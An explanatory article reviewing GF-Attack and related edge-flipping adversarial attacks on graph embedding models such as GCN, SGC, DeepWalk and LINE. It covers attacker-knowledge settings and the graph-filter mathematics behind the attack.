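# Restricted black-box adversarial attacks on graph embedding models

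## Graph embedding models and what an attacker can change

A graph embedding model is a machine-learning model that maps each node of a network to a vector, a short list of numbers. The network may consist of people and their friendships, accounts and payments, or papers and their citations. The model computes the vectors from the links and often from data about the nodes. An ordinary classifier can then use the vectors to predict, for example, a paper's subject or a borrower's credit rating.

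A node's vector depends on its neighbours, so someone can change the prediction for that node by adding or removing a few links, without changing the model. Doing this deliberately is called an adversarial attack. In a restricted black-box attack, the attacker knows the links and the node data but not the model's parameters, its predictions or the correct labels. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) proposed such an attack, called Graph Filter Attack (GF-Attack), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*. They tested it on four embedding models and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2020.

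### A graph written as matrices

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Take four papers, numbered 1 to 4, with citations between 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Three matrices describe this graph:

```
A = 0 1 1 0     D = 2 0 0 0     X = 1 0
    1 0 1 0         0 2 0 0         1 0
    1 1 0 1         0 0 3 0         1 1
    0 0 1 0         0 0 0 1         0 1
```

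The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The degree matrix D has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. The feature matrix X has one row per node. In this example, its first column records whether a paper contains the word "neural" and its second whether the paper contains "protein". Of these two words, paper 4 contains only "protein".

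Citations have a direction, but researchers in this field usually drop it, which makes A symmetric. A new edge between papers 1 and 4 therefore changes two entries of A and raises two entries of D. Many models rescale A by the degrees to get the normalised adjacency matrix, Â = D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2). In this matrix, the edge between i and j has weight 1/√(d_i d_j), so an edge between two nodes with many neighbours has less weight than one between two nodes with few.

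### The four models

The graph convolutional network, or GCN, comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It takes a weighted average over each node's neighbours and then applies a learned transformation. One layer computes

H′ = σ(D̃^(-1/2) Ã D̃^(-1/2) H W).

Here Ã = A + I is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, and D̃ holds the corresponding degrees. H contains the current vectors (the features X in the first layer), W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, paper 4 has degree 2 once it counts itself, and paper 3 has degree 4. Paper 4 keeps half of its own features and adds 1/√8, about 0.35, of paper 3's. Its row changes from (0, 1) to roughly (0.35, 0.85) before the learned weights are applied. The coefficients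 0.5 and 0.35 do not sum to one, so this is only loosely an average. A second layer repeats the operation, so paper 4 also receives information from papers 1 and 2, which are two steps away.

SGC, which Wu and colleagues published in 2019, is a GCN without the non-linear step. Once that step is gone, the weight matrices of all the layers merge into a single matrix Θ. Chang and colleagues write the K-layer model as

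Z = (Â + I)^K X Θ,

where Z contains the resulting vectors. The matrix Â + I does the same work as the matrix with self-edges in the GCN formula. Kipf and Welling in fact start from Â + I and replace it because repeated multiplication by it can make a deep network numerically unstable.

LINE and DeepWalk have no feature transformation at all. Each gives every node a vector of its own and adjusts the vectors until related nodes have similar ones. For LINE, two nodes are related if an edge joins them. In the variant that Chang and colleagues attack, training maximises

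Σ_ij A_ij [ log s(x_i · y_j) + b · E log s(−x_i · y_j′) ],

where x_i is the vector of node i, y_j is a second vector that represents node j in its role as a neighbour, and s is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term pulls the vectors of linked nodes together. The second pushes x_i away from nodes j′ that the training procedure draws at random, b of them for each edge, and E denotes the average over those draws.

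DeepWalk, by Perozzi and colleagues (2014), starts from random walks: it begins at a node, moves to a random neighbour, moves on from there, and records the sequence. It treats these sequences much as a word-embedding model treats sentences. The objective is close to LINE's, with A_ij replaced by an indicator c_ij:

Σ_ij c_ij [ log s(x_i · y_j) + b · E log s(−x_i · y_j′) ].

The indicator is 1 if nodes i and j occur within K steps of each other in a sampled walk. When K is 2, the walk 1–3–4 relates paper 1 to paper 4, although no edge joins them. When K is 1, DeepWalk reduces to LINE. Neither model uses X, and for classification researchers train a separate logistic regression on the finished vectors. Chang and colleagues can rewrite each of the four models as a filter that acts on node data, and GF-Attack depends on this.

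### Classifying papers in citation graphs

In the standard task, node classification, a model is given one large graph and the correct class of a few nodes, and it predicts the class of the rest. Kipf and Welling used three citation graphs, in which the nodes are papers and the classes are topics. Most later work on attacks uses the same graphs. The last column of the table follows from the first two.

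| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Edges per node, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 2.8 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |

*Every Node Counts* (2018) explains that the features in Cora and Citeseer are zeros and ones that mark whether each word from a dictionary occurs in a paper. Pubmed has real-valued scores that weight each word by its frequency. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 papers in Cora and 60 in Pubmed, but the model had the features and edges of every paper during training, including those it would later classify. This setup, called transductive learning, matters a good deal for the timing of an attack.

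Papers sometimes use different versions of a dataset under the same name. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, kept only each graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes that can all be reached from one another along edges. This reduces Citeseer to 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges. Chang and colleagues do the same and refer readers to the earlier paper for the sizes. But that paper does not list Pubmed, and the largest component of its Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, more than the whole Cora graph in the table. Both papers also label 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation, instead of 20 nodes per class. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

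### Nodes, edges and features as targets

Two groups showed in 2018 that graph models can be fooled. Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, which trains a simplified GCN without the non-linear step and uses it to score every permitted change to an edge or a feature. It makes the best change and scores again until it reaches its limit on changes. The changed graph also misleads other models, including DeepWalk. In parallel, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, using the target model's predicted labels as feedback. By deleting one edge near each node under attack, they cut a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2% on Cora and from 71.6% to 62.7% on Citeseer. Random deletions reduced it only to 78.5% and 67.6%. An exhaustive search over all the permitted deletions did barely better than the trained attacker,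 so those losses are close to the most that a single permitted deletion per node can cause. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still reports results for Nettack.

An attacker can in principle add or delete nodes or edges, or alter the features. Adding or deleting a node may change the size of A, whereas an edge flip, which adds an absent edge or deletes a present one, changes only entries within A. Chang and colleagues chose to flip edges because they consider this the most practical attack in real applications. Their only support for this claim is a citation of a 2012 paper on edge manipulation.

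There are other reasons to focus on edges. Dai and colleagues observe that a series of edge changes can reproduce the effect of adding or deleting a node. Edges are also the only input that all four victim models share, since DeepWalk and LINE do not use X.

Suppose a lender's credit-scoring model has learned that people with many creditworthy contacts tend to repay. A fraudster who cannot alter his own payment record can still befriend a dozen creditworthy people on a social network, and his score may rise. Dai and colleagues use this hypothetical example, and Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) repeat it in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, an extended version of the AAAI paper.

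In the four-paper graph, adding one false citation between papers 1 and 4 changes the first-layer mixture for paper 4 from about (0.35, 0.85) to (0.58, 0.62). This removes most of the lead that "protein" had over "neural", even though the text of paper 4 is unchanged.

Attack papers limit the attacker by a budget, the largest number of edge flips allowed. Chang and colleagues write it as β and set it to 1 in their main experiments. Since each flip changes two entries of A, the altered matrix A′ differs from A in 2β places. Citeseer has 4,732 edges, but the average paper there has fewer than three, so one flip can replace or remove a large part of the information the model has about a node's surroundings. With two changes allowed, accuracy could fall to 60% or lower, but Dai and colleagues thought that deleting two or more edges from such sparse graphs might no longer count as a small modification.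 A paper that has lost most of its citations may be inherently harder to classify, so a wrong prediction would not clearly show a weakness in the model.

Zügner and colleagues do not consider a budget enough to keep an attack unnoticed, so they also require the changed graph's degree distribution to pass a statistical test of similarity to the original. They allow the attacker to add a word to a paper's features only if it tends to occur together with words already there. GF-Attack's formulation limits changes only by the budget.

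A targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one or a few chosen nodes, while an untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall performance. GF-Attack is targeted, as were both attacks of 2018. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits a later paper by Zügner and Günnemann with the first untargeted attack. Dai and colleagues call their own targeted attack "non-targeted" because it succeeds if the chosen node is given any wrong class. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which change the target's own edges or features, and influencer attacks, which change only those of other nodes.

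### Attacks before and after training

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the victim model has finished training, while in a poisoning attack the attacker changes it first and the victim trains on the altered graph. In both cases, the attacker looks for the altered graph A′ within budget that most damages the vectors Z = M(A′, X; Θ*), where M is the model and Θ* its trained parameters. Under evasion, Θ* comes from training on the original graph A, so the attacker can treat it as a constant. Under poisoning, Θ* comes from training on A′, so every candidate change implies a new trained model, and the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another. Nettack avoids the nested problem by choosing its changes against the simplified model with fixed weights, after which the real victim trains on the altered graph.

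Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. Zügner and colleagues hold that the usual assumption of a fixed model fails in transductive learning, because the nodes to be classified are part of the graph the model must train on. Chang and colleagues call the fixed-model scenario more practical, and explain in the 2021 version that attackers seldom have access to training data. That reason is weaker for graphs than for images, and much depends on how often the operator retrains. If a lender retrains every month on its current network, anyone who can add a link today can change next month's training data. If the lender trains once and only updates the network afterwards, the attack is evasion.

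DeepWalk and LINE can only be attacked by poisoning, which means changing the graph before the model is trained on it. A GCN learns weight matrices, which its operator can apply to a changed graph to get new vectors without retraining. DeepWalk and LINE instead learn one vector per node and have no function that computes vectors for a new graph. An edge added after training therefore has no effect on the vectors until the operator retrains the model, which makes the attack a poisoning attack. For this reason, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, designed their attack on random-walk embeddings for poisoning. The AAAI paper states its problem with parameters that stay fixed during the attack, which cannot literally describe DeepWalk or LINE. The 2021 version states explicitly that these models can only be poisoned.

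## What "restricted black-box" means

Attacks on graph models also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker cannot see inside it. "Restricted black-box" means that the attacker has even less information than in the usual black-box setting, but researchers disagree about how much less. Dai and colleagues used the term in 2018 for an attacker who can query the victim model for predictions on some samples and must then attack other samples. Chang and colleagues used it a year later for an attacker who cannot query the model for predictions at all.

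### Queries on some samples

Dai and colleagues ranked their settings by the information the attacker can get. In a white-box attack, that information includes the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. In a practical black-box attack, the attacker sees only predictions, either with confidence scores or as hard labels, which give only the predicted class. In a restricted black-box attack, the attacker can query the model only about some samples and has to fool it on others.

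In their experiment on citation graphs, the samples are papers in one graph. RL-S2V, the attacker they trained by reinforcement learning, queried a GCN on 1,000 papers and then attacked 500 different papers without further access to the model. On Cora it cut accuracy on those 500 papers from 80.2% to 75.0%. An exhaustive search over the permitted deletions cut it to 70.8%, so RL-S2V did a little more than half of the possible damage. It came much closer to the maximum on the papers it could query.

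The definition does not mention the correct labels, but RL-S2V uses them because its reward depends on whether the model's prediction differs from the paper's correct class.

### No queries at all

Chang and colleagues also distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. Their white-box attacker has everything, and their "practical white-box" attacker has everything except the model's parameters. The latter has more than Dai's practical black-box attacker because it has the correct labels. Their restricted black-box attacker has only A, X and "limited knowledge of the model". It has no access to predictions, labels or parameters, so it makes no queries.

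Such an attacker cannot train a surrogate model as Nettack does, because the surrogate needs labels. The attacker also cannot check whether changing an edge had any effect. GF-Attack avoids both problems by estimating the damage to the graph filter, the matrix a model uses to mix the features of nearby nodes.

Chang and colleagues apply their definition inconsistently. They class RL-S2V as a restricted black-box attack and compare GF-Attack with it, although RL-S2V learns from the victim model's predictions. They do acknowledge that few published attacks strictly follow the setting.

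*Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines an even narrower setting called strict black-box. The attacker has no labels, cannot query the victim model, and knows nothing about it, not even its type. The table compares the settings.

| Setting | Parameters | Predictions | Labels | Input data | Number of queries | Type of victim model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
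| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | No limit | Known |
| Practical white-box, or grey-box (Chang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | All | No stated limit | Known |
| Restricted black-box (Dai and colleagues) | No | For some samples | Not specified, but RL-S2V uses them | All | No stated limit | Not specified |
| Restricted black-box (Chang and colleagues) | No | No | No | All edges and features | 0 | Partly known |
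| Strict black-box (Xu and colleagues) | No | No | No | All edges | 0 | Unknown |

Researchers also use "grey-box" in different ways. In the 2021 version of their paper, Chang and colleagues treat it as another name for practical white-box, in which the attacker has the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who has labels and some knowledge of the model's structure but makes no queries. Nettack fits the second description because it learns from a surrogate and does not need the victim model's output.

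Most definitions also omit the number of queries. Dai and colleagues set no maximum for RL-S2V and report no total, so it is hard to say how restricted their attacker was. An attacker with unlimited queries about 1,000 papers can learn a great deal about a model that classifies fewer than 3,000.

### What the GF-Attack attacker still knows

The attacker in the AAAI paper knows four things that an outsider might not.

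- **Every edge in the graph.** GF-Attack begins with a calculation on the whole normalised adjacency matrix Â, and it then scores a possible flip between the target and every other node. In a graph of 2,110 nodes, the size of the Citeseer component, this makes 2,109 candidates for each target.
- **Every node's features.** The matrix X appears in the attack formula even when the victim is DeepWalk or LINE, which ignore it.
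- **The family of the victim model.** Chang and colleagues use one formula against GCN and SGC and another against DeepWalk and LINE.
- **An assumed number of layers.** The formula contains a number K, which stands for the layers of a GCN or the window size of DeepWalk. They set K to 2 by default and gave the GCN and SGC victims two layers. DeepWalk had a window of 5, so in that case the assumption did not match the victim.

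The 2021 version removes the need to know the number of layers. Chang and colleagues prove that, if certain eigenvalues of Â are all negative, the attack score for GCN and SGC falls as K rises. An attacker can therefore pick a large K and raise that score, knowing the scores for all smaller K will be at least as high. Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for DeepWalk and LINE, provided K exceeds a threshold that depends on the graph. The proofs give a minimum score against shallower models, but the edge that maximises the score for K = 5 need not be the best edge against a two-layer model. In tests on Citeseer, every K they tried lowered the accuracy of every model they tried it on, which supports the practical claim.

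The 2021 version only partly removes the need to know the model's family. In the main experiments, Chang and colleagues use the GCN formula against every victim model, including DeepWalk and LINE, and they describe this as a "more black-box" setting. But they still state in the introduction that the attacker assumes the victim's type, and their algorithm still selects the formula by that type.

The attacker still needs the whole graph, but could apparently rank the candidate edges without knowing the features X by following the 2021 formula as written. The features enter that formula only through a factor computed from the original graph, which is the same for every candidate edge and so cannot change the ranking.

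The attack also assumes that the victim model works by filtering, which means that it combines node data through a matrix derived from the edges and then transforms the result. Chang and colleagues state this assumption formally. It covers a large class of models, but it still requires some knowledge of the victim.

### The objection that any knowledge is too much

Xu and colleagues argue that real attackers cannot find out even basic facts about a model, such as whether it is a graph neural network or uses random walks. They also consider queries unrealistic, because the operator would notice and block them. Their example is a commercial bank that predicts credit risk from its lending network. Only the bank's staff use the model, so a customer who wants a better score cannot see its predictions or learn how it works.

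They also have a technical reason. A GCN mostly smooths features, making linked nodes more alike, but other models also preserve sharp differences between neighbours. An attack designed for smoothing models may damage a part of the signal that the others hardly use, so guessing the wrong model family could make the attack much weaker.

Xu and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2020, before the extended GF-Attack paper appeared. The extended paper does not discuss the strict setting, but its experiments partly answer the objection. GF-Attack used one formula for all victims and flipped one edge per target. When the victims trained on the altered graph, their accuracy fell by 5.6 to 13.3 percentage points across five models and three graphs. One of the five models was ChebyNet, a relative of GCN whose filter has learned coefficients, so the attacker could not have known the exact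 filter in advance. On Cora, ChebyNet lost 9.1 points and GCN lost 5.6.

This is good evidence that GF-Attack can work when the attacker doesn't know the exact model family, at least among these models. The evidence is weaker for models that differ more from a GCN, because Chang and colleagues tested only citation graphs, where smoothing tends to work well.

The strict attack also involves some guesswork, because the attacker must choose k, the distance over which to measure the effect of a change, without knowing the victim model. Xu and colleagues recommend 1 or 2 against models such as GCN, and more to capture larger patterns in the graph. GF-Attack requires a similar choice of K, but the strict attack uses the same formula for every model family.

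The strict attacker clearly needs less input than the restricted one. The code Xu and colleagues published on GitHub requires only the adjacency matrix and no node features. Otherwise the two settings differ little, and Xu and colleagues place GF-Attack in both. Their introduction lists it as restricted black-box because it needs limited knowledge of the victim, while their experimental section calls it an attack "under the strict black-box setting". In those experiments they ranked edges by the GCN formula whatever the victim was, so GF-Attack ran without knowing the victim's model family.

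### Attacks filed under the wrong label

Later papers have sometimes misclassified GF-Attack. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a hard-label attack, in which the attacker obtains predicted labels by querying the target model. But GF-Attack takes as input the two matrices, the target node, the budget and two numerical settings, and no step of its algorithm queries the target model.

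Surveys use broader categories, which can hide the same difference. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a black-box attacker has the adjacency matrix, the features and the victim's output, and the category includes both RL-S2V and GF-Attack. The survey separates attacks that query from attacks that proceed "in an unsupervised fashion", but a reader who sees only the heading would assume that GF-Attack uses the output. The earlier survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) defines all black-box attacks as attacks with queries on some of the samples, which is what Dai calls restricted. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), "restricted black-box" means an attack without any prior knowledge of the target model, which is close to what Xu and colleagues call strict.

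These differences matter when comparing results. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports results for what it calls the "most limited black-box scenario", where the attacker has no access to the victim model's type, parameters or outputs. On the Reddit graph, the attack raised the share of misclassified targets above 90%, compared with 8.45% for one of the victim models on the clean graph. GF-Attack's smaller losses of 5.6 to 13.3 points aren't directly comparable, because the injection attacker uses a surrogate GCN, which normally needs labels to train, and adds a new node instead of flipping one edge. The graphs and the measure of success also differ.

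The attacks are better classified by whether the attacker queries the victim model and whether the attacker has labels than by the name "restricted black-box". RL-S2V makes a limited number of queries and uses labels. Nettack uses labels but makes no queries. GF-Attack and the strict attack use neither queries nor labels.

### When an attacker sees the graph but no outputs

Chang and colleagues call their restricted setting the most practical one because, they argue, input data is usually the only information an attacker can easily obtain. This is plausible when the graph is public and the model is private. Anyone can collect citations between papers, links between web pages or, on some social networks, lists of who follows whom. Bitcoin transactions are also public, while an exchange that screens accounts for fraud has good reason to keep its model secret.

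It is much less plausible for the bank. If outsiders cannot query the bank's credit model, they presumably cannot see its lending network either, yet the strict attack needs every edge. Some of the test data has the same problem. Xu and colleagues test their attack on a network of 34,210 phone users built from China Telecom call logs, and Dai and colleagues use a day of e-commerce transactions with more than 8 million edges. In both cases the company that runs the service has the whole graph, while a fraudulent customer would normally see only his own connections. An insider or someone who stole the database could see all of it, but might also be able to get the model or the labels.

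Attackers also usually know something about the model's outputs. A loan applicant learns whether the bank has accepted him, and someone who runs fake accounts notices when the platform deletes one. In both cases the attacker learns the hard label of one node. The no-query assumption is cautious for such attackers, since they could do at least as well with this extra information.

The restricted black-box assumption fits poisoning best, because the attacker has no finished model to query, although an earlier version may exist. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* notes that, for the same reason, an attacker who depends on queries generally cannot poison the model.

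Some attacks do the opposite, using more of the model's output and less of the graph. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker queries the victim model and receives confidence scores for the target node. The attack on node classification assumes that the target node's neighbours are known. This suits a user who can see his own contacts and score but cannot download the rest of the network.

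According to Chang and colleagues, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) instead consider an attacker who can access only a subset of the nodes and choose only a few as targets. GF-Attack has no such limit, since any node may be the other end of the new edge. It also needs the full edge list for its first calculation. An attacker with only part of a network could run GF-Attack on that part, but Chang and colleagues did not test how much damage it would do.

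## Embedding models as graph filters

An attacker who has only the edges and the features can still calculate part of what many embedding models calculate. Chang and colleagues write such a model in two steps:

X̃ = h(S)X,  Z = σ(X̃Θ).

The model first multiplies the features X by its graph filter h(S), which depends only on the edges, to get the mixed features X̃. It then multiplies X̃ by its learned weights Θ and applies a function σ. The attacker doesn't know Θ but can calculate X̃ without it, both before and after flipping an edge. GF-Attack rates edge flips by their expected damage to the first step.

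In an evasion attack the weights Θ stay fixed, so an edge flip can change the vectors Z only by changing X̃. But a change in X̃ need not change Z. If a node's row in X̃ changes by δ, its row in X̃Θ changes by δΘ, which can be zero even when δ is large. For example, if the row of Θ for the word "neural" is zero, an edge that changes only the "neural" entry in a paper's row of X̃ leaves the paper's vector unchanged. An attacker without Θ cannot rule this out and has to assume that large changes in X̃ usually change Z.

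### Signals, shifts and filters

The vocabulary comes from graph signal processing, which adapts methods for sound and images to data on networks. A graph signal assigns one number to every node. Each column of X is a graph signal, so Cora has 1,433 signals on the same graph.

A shift matrix S has a zero wherever no edge joins two different nodes. Multiplying a signal by S replaces each node's number with a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers and possibly its own. The adjacency matrix A and the normalised matrix Â are both shift matrices. Multiplying by S twice brings in numbers from two steps away. A polynomial filter adds up these powers, each with its own coefficient:

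h(S) = a₀I + a₁S + a₂S² + … + a_K S^K.

An eigenvector of S is a signal that multiplying by S only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. If S is symmetric, a graph with n nodes has n orthogonal eigenvectors, and every signal is a weighted sum of them. In matrix form, S = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and the diagonal of Λ contains the eigenvalues. The set of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

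Polynomial filters are easy to analyse. If S scales an eigenvector by λ, then S² scales it by λ², S³ scales it by λ³, and so h(S) scales it by h(λ). A filter splits a signal into its eigenvector parts, multiplies each part by h(λ), called the response, and adds the parts back together.

### Low-pass filtering on a four-node path

Deleting the citation between papers 1 and 3 from the earlier four-paper graph leaves the path 1–2–3–4. Its degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and its normalised adjacency matrix is

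```
Â = 0     0.71  0     0
    0.71  0     0.5   0
    0     0.5   0     0.71
    0     0     0.71  0
```

The table gives its four eigenvectors and the response of the filter (Â + I)², which Chang and colleagues use for a two-layer model.

| Eigenvalue λ | Eigenvector (papers 1 to 4) | Sign changes along the path | Response (λ + 1)² | Squared response (λ + 1)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41, 0.58, 0.58, 0.41 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
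| 0.5 | 0.58, 0.41, −0.41, −0.58 | 1 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| −0.5 | 0.58, −0.41, −0.41, 0.58 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| −1 | 0.41, −0.58, 0.58, −0.41 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, I − Â, as a graph's frequencies. An eigenvector x of Â with eigenvalue λ therefore has frequency 1 − λ, which gives 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 on the path. If x has length one, its frequency equals the sum of (x_i/√d_i − x_j/√d_j)² over all edges, so a low frequency means that linked nodes have similar values once each value is divided by the square root of its node's degree.

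The filter (Â + I)² is low-pass, meaning it keeps low frequencies and suppresses high ones. The squared response is the factor by which the filter multiplies the squared length of each part of the signal. This factor is 16 for the smoothest part and 0 for the most jagged part.

If a word occurs only in papers 1 and 2, its signal is (1, 1, 0, 0). The filter turns this into (2.91, 3.16, 1.35, 0.35), and the two papers with the word still have the highest values. If the word occurs only in papers 1 and 3 instead, the signal is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the filter returns (1.85, 2.41, 2.10, 1.41). Paper 2 now has the highest value although it doesn't contain the word. About 97% of the first signal's squared length lies in the two smoothest eigenvectors. Almost half of the second signal's squared length lies in the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, which the filter removes.

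An eigenvalue of exactly −1 occurs only if some connected part of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes form two groups and every edge runs between them. On the path, the groups are the odd and the even papers. Real citation graphs can have eigenvalues close to −1. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (Qiu et al., 2017) reports a smallest eigenvalue of −0.971 for the largest component of Cora. The filter (Â + I)² maps this eigenvalue to about 0.0008 and the largest eigenvalue, 1, to 4.

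Smoothing helps in citation graphs because papers usually cite others on the same topic. Kipf and Welling compared a network that ignores the edges with one that applies the filter Â + I in each layer. The filter raised accuracy from 55.1% to 79.2% on Cora, but only from 71.4% to 77.4% on Pubmed. An attacker who can disable the filter could therefore reduce accuracy more on Cora.

### SGC and GCN

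The filter formulation follows directly for SGC, because without a non-linear step its K layers multiply out to

S(… S(SXΘ₁)Θ₂ …)Θ_K = S^K X Θ,  where Θ = Θ₁Θ₂…Θ_K.

With S = Â + I, this is the formula given earlier, and the filter (Â + I)^K has the eigenvectors of Â and the response (λ + 1)^K. Wu and colleagues point out that computing S^K X involves no learning, and they treat it as preprocessing, after which training SGC amounts to ordinary logistic regression. An attacker with the graph and the features can do the same preprocessing, whatever labels the victim later trains on.

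However, the SGC that Wu and colleagues built uses the self-edge matrix from GCN, S̃ = D̃^(-1/2) Ã D̃^(-1/2), for S instead of Â + I. The largest response of (Â + I)^K is 2^K, which reaches 1,024 at K = 10, while the largest response of S̃^K is always 1. In their tests on the citation graphs with K from 2 to 10, accuracy with Â + I tended to fall as K rose, and accuracy with S̃ was higher and more stable.

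A different problem with using Â alone is that its odd powers give high frequencies a negative response and its even powers give the eigenvalue −1 the same response as 1. Wu and colleagues prove that adding self-edges reduces the highest frequency. On the citation graphs, it fell from about 2 to about 1.5, so the smallest eigenvalue rose from about −1 to about −0.5.

On the four-node path, S̃ has eigenvalues of about 1, 0.73, 0.17 and −0.23, and the responses of two layers are 1, 0.53, 0.03 and 0.05. The responses of (Â + I)², divided by 4, are 1, 0.56, 0.06 and 0. The two filters are close on this graph, and both are roughly low-pass.

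Â + I and S̃ differ more at nodes with many neighbours. Suppose a paper and all its neighbours have nine citations each. The paper's own features have half the total weight with Â + I and a tenth with S̃. The two matrices also generally have different eigenvectors, because adding self-edges changes how every edge is rescaled.

Chang and colleagues write GCN with S̃ but derive the attack on both GCN and SGC from Â + I, without explaining the switch. A summary table in their 2021 version gives a third choice for both models, L^sym − I, which equals −Â. This seems to be a slip, since the attack formula in the same paper still uses Â + I.

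GCN presents a further difficulty because of its non-linear step. As *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) writes it, a two-layer GCN computes

Z = softmax( S̃ · ReLU(S̃XΘ₀) · Θ₁ ).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. The ReLU comes between the two copies of S̃, so they cannot merge into S̃². For example, if a node averages two neighbours with values 1 and −1, averaging before ReLU gives 0, but averaging after it gives 0.5.

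For each column of the hidden layer, ReLU acts like a diagonal matrix M with a 1 for each node whose value is positive and a 0 for the rest. The column is then filtered by S̃MS̃ instead of S̃². Because M depends on the learned weights Θ₀, an attacker without those weights cannot calculate the true filter. With only one layer, there is a single filtering step and no ReLU between steps, so GCN and SGC coincide.

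Chang and colleagues therefore extend the filter from SGC to GCN by analogy, because Wu and colleagues showed that the two models filter similarly. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (2021) likewise describes both with a single linear formula. The accuracy figures from Wu and colleagues' experiments also support the analogy. SGC and GCN scored 81.0% and 81.4% on Cora, 71.9% and 70.9% on Citeseer, and 78.9% and 79.0% on Pubmed.

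But the spectral analysis by Wu and colleagues concerns the linear model. They conclude from the accuracy figures that GCN's power "likely" comes mainly from repeated propagation. Two models can be equally accurate on a clean graph and still respond differently to a new edge, so only an attack on a real GCN can show how well the analogy holds.

### DeepWalk and LINE

DeepWalk and LINE have no layers or feature matrix, so it is less obvious that they act as graph filters. The connection comes from Qiu and colleagues, who worked out what these models converge to in training.

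For LINE, the derivation starts from the training objective given earlier. Assume that training draws node j with probability d_j/vol(G), where vol(G) is the sum of all degrees. (LINE in fact draws in proportion to d_j^(3/4), which according to Qiu and colleagues leads to a similar result.) Write z_ij for the product x_i · y_j. All the terms that involve the pair i and j then add up to

A_ij log s(z_ij) + b (d_i d_j / vol(G)) log s(−z_ij).

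Setting the derivative with respect to z_ij to zero gives A_ij s(−z_ij) = b (d_i d_j / vol(G)) s(z_ij). Since s(z)/s(−z) = e^z, the best value is

z_ij = log( vol(G) A_ij / (b d_i d_j) ).

This step assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every z_ij to take its best value independently of the others. In matrix form, LINE factorises log( (vol(G)/b) D⁻¹AD⁻¹ ) into products of these vectors, with the logarithm applied to each entry separately.

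The four-node path has vol(G) = 6. With one random draw per edge (b = 1), the target is log 3, or about 1.10, for papers 1 and 2, and log 1.5, or about 0.41, for papers 2 and 3. An edge has a lower target if both its ends have many other edges. Papers 1 and 3 have no edge between them, so their target is log 0, which is minus infinity.

For DeepWalk, Qiu and colleagues count how often two nodes occur near each other in the random walks. An earlier result on word embeddings gives the target for a pair as the logarithm of its observed frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance, minus log b. As the walks get longer, the share of cases in which node j comes k steps after node i approaches (d_i/vol(G)) (P^k)_ij. Here P = D⁻¹A contains the probabilities of moving from each node to each neighbour. Averaging over all distances up to the window size K gives the matrix

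log( (vol(G)/(bK)) (P + P² + … + P^K) D⁻¹ ).

For K = 1 this is LINE's matrix. With K = 2 and b = 1, the entry for papers 1 and 3 on the path is log 0.75, or about −0.29, because a walk can go from one to the other in two steps. The entry for papers 1 and 4, which are three steps apart, is still minus infinity. The proof assumes a connected graph that is not bipartite, so it doesn't cover the path, but the formula is still a fair illustration.

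The filter appears once the powers of P are written in terms of Â. Since P^k D⁻¹ = D^(-1/2) Â^k D^(-1/2), the matrix inside the logarithm is, apart from a constant,

D^(-1/2) · (1/K)(Â + Â² + … + Â^K) · D^(-1/2).

The middle part is a polynomial filter with response (λ + λ² + … + λ^K)/K. On the path with K = 2, the responses are 1, 0.375, −0.125 and 0, so this filter is also low-pass. LINE's filter, with K = 1, has response λ. It is not low-pass, because it gives the most jagged eigenvector as much weight as the smoothest, with the opposite sign. Longer windows favour the large positive eigenvalues more strongly. On Cora with K = 10, Qiu and colleagues found that the filter removed all the negative eigenvalues and the small positive ones.

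Chang and colleagues fit this into their two-step form by using the identity matrix, divided by b, as the input signal, so each node starts with a signal that is non-zero only at that node. Θ has no unknown values because the derivation already gives the result of optimal training, and the logarithm replaces σ.

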